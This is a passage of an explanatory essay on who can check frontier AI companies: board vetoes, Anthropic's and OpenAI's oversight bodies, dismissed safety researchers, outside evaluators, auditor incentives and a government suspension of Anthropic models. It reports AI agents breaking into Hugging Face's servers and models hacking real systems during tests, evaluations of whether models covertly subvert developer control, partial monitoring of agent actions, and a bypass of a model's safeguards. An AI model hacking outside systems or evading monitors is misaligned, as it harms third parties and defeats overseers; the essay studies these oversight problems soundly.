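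A veto also helps only if several other things go right. Suppose a dangerous model is due for release. Its testers have to notice the danger, their warning has to reach the committee, the members have to believe it, and they have to be willing to overrule the chief executive. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the committee stops the model only about 41% of the time:

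0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

If the experts disagree and the members are only 50% likely to believe the right one, the figure falls to about 26%. If every warning reached the committee, it would rise only to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a committee needs a way to judge warnings as well as the power to act on them.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic gives part of the decision to an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 policy, this officer and the chief executive both had to approve training or releasing a model, based on reports about its abilities and safeguards. They told the board and the trust before going ahead with a release.

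Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became the officer in 2024. As a scientist, he can question a technical report in ways the director cannot, and he can refuse approval without first convincing a board of novices. But he also owns part of the company, and he would have to say no to a chief executive he founded it with.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide a check from people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust had five trustees, who owned no shares in the company and would choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that let it elect one director at first and would later let it elect a majority of the board.

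Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot approve or block a model. If its trustees thought a release was dangerous, they would have to rely on the directors they had appointed, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. That might work over several months, but it would be hard to do within days. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement failed, but it also means the trustees could lose their power if enough investors object to how they use it.

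One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who argued with Yudkowsky about whether developers can learn from earlier failures. He left in 2024 to work for the US government. The other four came mostly from global health, charity and public policy. In 2025 the trust chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director. He knows far more than most alignment researchers about running a large company, but he would probably have the same difficulty as the shipping financier if two researchers disagreed about a model.

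### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal power to do this because the nonprofit's board controlled the business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no direct say in OpenAI's governance, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes.

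Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. He rejoined the board in March 2024, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. The crisis also prompted OpenAI to start planning its restructuring, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

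OpenAI's directors legally controlled the company, but most of its value lay in what its employees knew, and the employees could take that knowledge to Microsoft. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors gave the employees little evidence to justify firing Sam Altman, a chief executive the employees knew, and nearly all of them sided with him.

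The dismissal is limited evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. No release was at issue, and a law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that product safety concerns were not the cause. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, the board could not have judged a model's safety well, because it depended on the chief executive for its information.

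Employees might also accept a delayed product more calmly than the loss of their leader. This is a good reason to give a committee the narrow power to stop a release, so that its members don't have to choose between approving a model and dismissing the chief executive. But a committee that stopped a very profitable model for a year would threaten the same jobs and investments as one that dismissed the chief executive, and it would have to persuade the same employees and investors.

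### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that had examined the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes it actually fired him for warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni, who was also fired, said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI, the three researchers said Balesni had taken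 care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Wang said OpenAI fired her for looking at an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she explains that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove that access afterwards.

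OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told reporters that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter mentioned, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

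OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it, which rules the three broke or what the further breach of trust was. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and may protect the researchers as well as the company. But outsiders cannot tell whether the three were careless with secrets, were punished for their views, or both.

According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all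 three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whatever its reasons for the dismissals, so its agreement is little evidence of what those reasons were.

OpenAI's later actions are better evidence of its intentions. Korbak and Balesni feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although it had also promised independent assessments under an accord with the White House. It is still unclear from the agreements why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

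The dismissals could weaken the Safety and Security Committee even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The committee depends on employees to tell it and outside evaluators about problems, and the letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Those colleagues cannot see the evidence against the three either, so they have to guess which conversations are safe. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would let employees raise concerns without guessing and make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken them.

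### Why the people with a veto asked for help

According to the letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies used the term in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

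An early version of the petition listed 1,171 employees. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after the petition's release. Wang later put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of the employees at leading AI companies. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the petition or preferred not to sign, so we can't tell from the total what AI employees as a whole think.

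The petition did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

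The petition's signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic also publicly supported the petition, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Amodei and Kaplan already had the authority to hold back Anthropic's models. They might want more than that because, according to the petition, each company is under intense pressure from competitors not to slow down alone.

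OpenAI's framework makes a similar allowance for competition. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The rule is sensible if the danger already exists whatever OpenAI does, but it also means a careless decision at one company can make it harder for a cautious person at another to say no.

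### Should the people in charge understand alignment?

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists conditions that a project to build very capable AI should meet. Yudkowsky drafted the list in 2017, and MIRI published it five years later. One condition is "trustworthy command", which requires the people in charge to understand alignment themselves. Others include strong security and a commitment to the common good. MIRI said in 2017 that no existing project met all of its conditions.

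None of the five companies' rules requires leaders to be able to understand a safety warning themselves. Anthropic comes closest in practice, because Amodei and Kaplan are both scientists who have worked on AI safety. A leader who understood a warning would not have to decide which adviser to trust. In the example of the dangerous model, this would improve on the committee's 50% chance of believing the right expert.

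But someone has to decide whether a leader understands alignment, and novices are no better at judging that than at judging advisers. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's list, Rob Bensinger of MIRI writes that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relies on unrealistically optimistic assumptions. Very few people would pass a test set by MIRI, though company leaders would probably pass one set by their own companies.

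Even experts might fail each other on an exam, because an examiner who asked which goal a company should give its AI system would have to take a side in their disagreements. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests that it could be easier to align a system with everything a person wants than to have it put a strawberry on a plate without harmful side effects. The strawberry task is simpler, but she thinks it is hard to define which side effects count as harmful. Yudkowsky replies that working out what people want would be much harder than training a system to accept correction.

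MIRI's conditions suggest a test that takes less expertise to apply. MIRI wanted developers to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that a system is safe. A board could ask its chief executive to write these assumptions down before a release, then pay the pessimist to look for any that were missing. A chief executive who could not explain what the safety case depended on would fail, and the board could reach that verdict without knowing who was right about the model. A chief executive could still pass the test and be wrong about the system's safety.

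Understanding AI safety is also not enough to determine how a leader should use power. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led its team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He reportedly played a key part in removing Altman that November, but supported his return within days.

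## Can outside auditors be relied on?

Shareholders do not have to take a company's word about its profits, because auditors from another firm check its accounts against invoices and bank records. The director's board could similarly ask evaluators to examine the model, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that assess a model or its safeguards. They could probably follow the argument between the optimist and the pessimist better than any of the seven directors. But the director would find it as hard to choose evaluators as to choose between researchers, and the company would decide what the evaluators see.

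Until recently, AI companies mostly invited evaluators to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends on the company's precautions as well as on the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught them. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models scheme, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as its employees.

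### What did six companies promise the White House?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and accepted dates for putting those layers in place.

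| Layer | Who is responsible | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | The company | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Checks that those controls work | A team inside the company | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An outside assessment of whether they work | An auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
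| Oversight of everyone above | An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls it a light regulatory approach, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that had not hired an auditor by December 31 would face embarrassment but no fine. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and wait years for a report.

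The signatories also left open who counts as an auditor. Business Standard reports that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing, though they promised to meet regularly to work out standards. Some bills before Congress would require evaluators to have a licence, but the accord does not. Its wording could cover an alignment laboratory, an accounting firm or a consultancy founded by the company's former managers. A board of novices would probably be most reassured by the accounting firm, because its name would be familiar.

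The auditor's task is also narrower than it sounds. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Suppose the director's company has a monitor that reads one in every hundred actions its AI agents take. If it reliably reads that one, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, although nobody looks at the other 99. The company would still decide whether one in a hundred is enough. But a novice can have more confidence in an auditor who answers only the narrow question, because a second auditor could check the answer as a matter of fact.

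### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the work would support its commitments under the accord, although most of the work goes beyond checking whether controls operate as intended. The table is based on the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

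| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
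| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Some findings, though most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the terms at length, lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. One clear example would disprove any of the first three. Confirming them is much harder, since Apollo would have to show that something never happened, or would not happen under any demanding test. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, including some unreleased ones, versions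 of models saved partway through training, training data, and logs of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep the public from learning what candid employees tell Apollo.

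Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant the team's requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send a complete, unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. The committee therefore has a source of information that neither OpenAI's chief executive nor its employees control, though its members must still decide whether to believe it.

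These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings and the public received a summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

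### Is it "employee-like access"?

After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Critics say the November agreements break that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed weeks earlier, called Altman's commitment an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

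OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. They may well have deep access, but that does not show they have the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has said its terms are too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An outsider can conclude that the critics are right about the promise without knowing anything about alignment, because two of the evaluators themselves say they lack the promised access.

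It is less clear how much access OpenAI should give. Its trade secrets are valuable, and AI companies worry that evaluators could pass them to competitors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. By that standard, hardly any audit inside an AI company has been independent. Zvi is less critical. He welcomes the pilots because OpenAI chose to hold them, but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This omission is strange, because those checks would be the easiest part of the work for a second team to verify.

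Lack of time can limit outside evaluators as much as lack of access. When two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, and eventually six. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the board of directors in the example relied on an evaluation like this, its decision would depend partly on AI agents' analysis of an AI model.

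### Anthropic opens its books to METR

Anthropic has given METR deeper access to study one question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff examined internal figures on how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it uses, saw test results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). They thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

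METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and might even be a safety reason. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The public therefore cannot check the assessment and has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent than Anthropic and at least as competent, but a novice cannot tell from the report whether both are true.

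Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator has reached any conclusion. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and had found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR helped uncover the fourth case just by asking for transcripts, which did not require it to be a better judge of alignment than Anthropic.

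### What happened when METR marked Anthropic's work

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In support, it said the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. One reason it gave for the second claim was its experience with earlier models, the kind of evidence that Yudkowsky thinks will fail when it matters most. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

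METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low as of July, though this was their best guess. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

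The two expert bodies agreed that the risk was low, but their reasons matter more here than their agreement. A minister who read only the conclusions might treat them as two pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's safeguards and training made its models safe, similar methods might keep the next ones safe too. If the July models were safe because they were not capable enough to do much damage, that reassurance will weaken with each more capable model, and METR's other work at Anthropic found that capabilities were rising quickly.

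Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". They did not inspect the company's systems or look for evidence missing from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read both the published report and METR's criticism of it would therefore not have seen some of the reasons for the criticism.

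METR's reviews of what Anthropic wrote about automated research follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought uninformative because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

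The director could learn something from these reviews without being able to judge them, because an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have written them. She could also understand the miscounted answer, a mistake that anyone with the survey could confirm. But Anthropic wrote the disputed early-warning threshold, changed it in the August report and decides what to do if a model crosses it, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

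### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

METR says on its website that donations fund its work and that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and lend it equipment and desks. Other evaluators take fees. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had sometimes paid private consultants for such work, and that the payment did not depend on their findings. OpenAI has a similar rule for the outside assessors it pays.

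Such a rule stops a company from paying directly for a favourable verdict. But a consultant who finds that a model is dangerous keeps this year's fee and may still worry about being hired next year. Goodfire has more money at stake. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a laboratory that might be worth billions to the company it assesses is in an awkward position even if it refuses to sell.

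Donations avoid this problem, but a sceptic could suspect that donors who fear AI push METR towards alarm. METR's reviews are some evidence against this, since in all three METR agreed that the risk was low.

People also move between these organisations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, spent years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Few people could do this work without having been close to a developer or a major donor. Evaluators also move to developers, and one who hopes to join a company has a reason to be tactful about that company. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone moves between evaluator and developer.

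An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs the developer to give it access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not depend on OpenAI's money, found a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed. Developers also shape the rules in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers routinely give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit an unfixed flaw. But a developer that sets the terms of access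 can also decide not to renew it.

A small calculation shows how much damage limited access can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the director's model has a serious fault. An evaluator with full access would find it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator reports no fault, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that one exists anyway:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

| Evaluator | Chance of reporting the fault if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean report |
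|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Full access, reports everything | 80% | 5% |
| Full access, keeps quiet about half of what it finds | 40% | 13% |
| Can find only half as many faults, reports everything | 40% | 13% |
| Can find only half as many, and keeps quiet about half of those | 20% | 17% |

An honest evaluator who sees too little is no more useful to the board than one who sees everything and hides half of it. The board also could not tell their clean reports apart unless the honest evaluator could say what it had not seen. The right to disclose redactions and refusals, which Apollo, METR and Transluce all negotiated, is therefore more valuable than it may appear.

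### Does it matter who chooses the auditor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they created from mortgages, and could switch to a more generous agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. The fees explain only part of this, because the agencies also relied on statistical models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An analyst whom the banks weren't paying would have made many of the same mistakes using those models. The ratings are a warning for AI, but we can't tell from them how much of the error came from conflicts of interest.

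*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to make pollution auditors more reliable in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years, and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it. For those factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

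Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Suppose the seven factories in every 100 that auditors reported really were over the limit. Then 52 of the 93 they cleared (56%) were over it too. That is close to the rate for all factories, so the regulator learned almost nothing from an auditor's approval.

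The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old errors did not come mainly from a lack of skill. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

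This is strong evidence against letting a developer pick and pay its own auditor, as the White House accord allows. It also suggests that the arrangement is more to blame than the auditors' character. But an engineer with the right instrument could remeasure the emissions from all of these factories.

### Can anyone re-check an alignment audit?

Repeat measurements discourage an auditor from lying because he expects them to expose him. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flattering report is worth $60,000 to an auditor in future business, and that he loses $500,000 if someone shows it to be false. If engineers re-check one report in five and catch 95% of the false ones, his expected loss is more than he gains:

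0.2 × 0.95 × $500,000 = $95,000

Now suppose he audits AI models, and a second team would have only a 10% chance of showing that his verdict was wrong. His expected loss falls to $10,000. Even if the second team re-checked every report he wrote, the loss would be only $50,000, and flattery would still pay.

Some parts of an alignment audit are nearly as easy to re-check as the smoke from a factory. A second team can repeat a test and compare the scores, check the logs to see whether a monitor was running, or recount the answers in a survey. It can also plant faults in copies of a model and see whether the auditor finds them, as the director might do to test the optimist's search method. Planted faults give a board a known answer to compare with the auditor's findings, much as the regulator in Gujarat had an independent reading to compare with each auditor's figure. Auditors have a good reason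 to do this work carefully if they know that someone may repeat it.

The director's question, whether several thousand clean trials and a search that found nothing are good enough evidence that the model is safe, is one of the parts that are hard to re-check. A second team could disagree with the first without showing it to be wrong. If the teams agreed, both might be relying on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's case far from adequate, and no instrument can show whether they or Anthropic better understood what an adequate case would require.

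Random assignment and central payment would still be worth having, because neither requires anyone to measure alignment. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators. Evaluators would then have no reason to please a client, but honest ones might still disagree. In Gujarat, a different honest auditor would have reported roughly the same reading for a given factory. But if half the evaluators on the list thought like the optimist and half like the pessimist, the verdict on the director's model would depend on who was assigned. Anyone who wanted a particular verdict would then try to influence who got onto the list.

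## What happens when governments decide?

A government could keep the list of evaluators and assign them to developers, much as the Gujarat trial assigned pollution auditors to factories. Unlike an auditor, it can also order a company to stop. But most ministers and officials are novices in AI, so they too must choose whose advice to act on. In June 2026 the US government became the first to force a company to withdraw a frontier model from general use.

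### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past those safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

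Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

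Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or to give a foreigner in the United States access to them, and could face criminal penalties if it disobeyed. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Anthropic complied, although others doubted that the law covered the case, because customers use these models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access.

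The two sides described the danger differently. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It understood that officials had learned of a way around one of Fable's safeguards, but they had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic found a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass.

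On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to MeriTalk, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process. Some people also had reason to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging retaliation.

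After the order, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 30 the company announced in a short notice, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would start restoring access the next day. The notice gave no reasons, so readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, officials had changed their minds, or the two had struck a bargain.

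### What could each side check?

Anthropic's main technical claim was unusually easy to test. Someone could give the same software to Fable, with the bypass, and to GPT-5.5, and count the flaws each found. Officials could have done this before sending the letter, and Anthropic says it did so afterwards. The 80 experts had expertise that outsiders can recognise, because in cybersecurity a flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. But they signed within two days of the order, and most probably relied on Anthropic's description of the bypass instead of trying it, so their letter is weaker evidence than 80 separate tests would have been.

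The claim about foreign intelligence services was different because neither Anthropic nor the experts could check it without seeing what the officials had seen. Governments often have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether it is strong or invented. Officials could have shown the evidence to a judge or to a few experts with security clearances.

Even if both sides had agreed on every fact about the bypass, they might have disagreed about what followed. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. If that is true, finding one reveals very little about a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has safeguards too weak for release. If testers can find a narrow bypass for all of the weak models and for 95% of the others, then finding one raises the probability that a model is weak from 10% to only 10.5%:

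0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

A bypass that works on nearly everything would be much more informative. If testers can find one for half of the weak models and 5% of the others, finding one raises the probability that a model is weak to 53%.

This supports Anthropic's objection that recalling models for narrow weaknesses would halt almost every new release in the industry. A cautious official could argue that those releases should perhaps be halted, since models whose safeguards can all be bypassed may all be too dangerous, but that would be a reason to restrict every comparable model, not only Anthropic's. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake in how people interpreted the bypass, because it had just withdrawn a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use.

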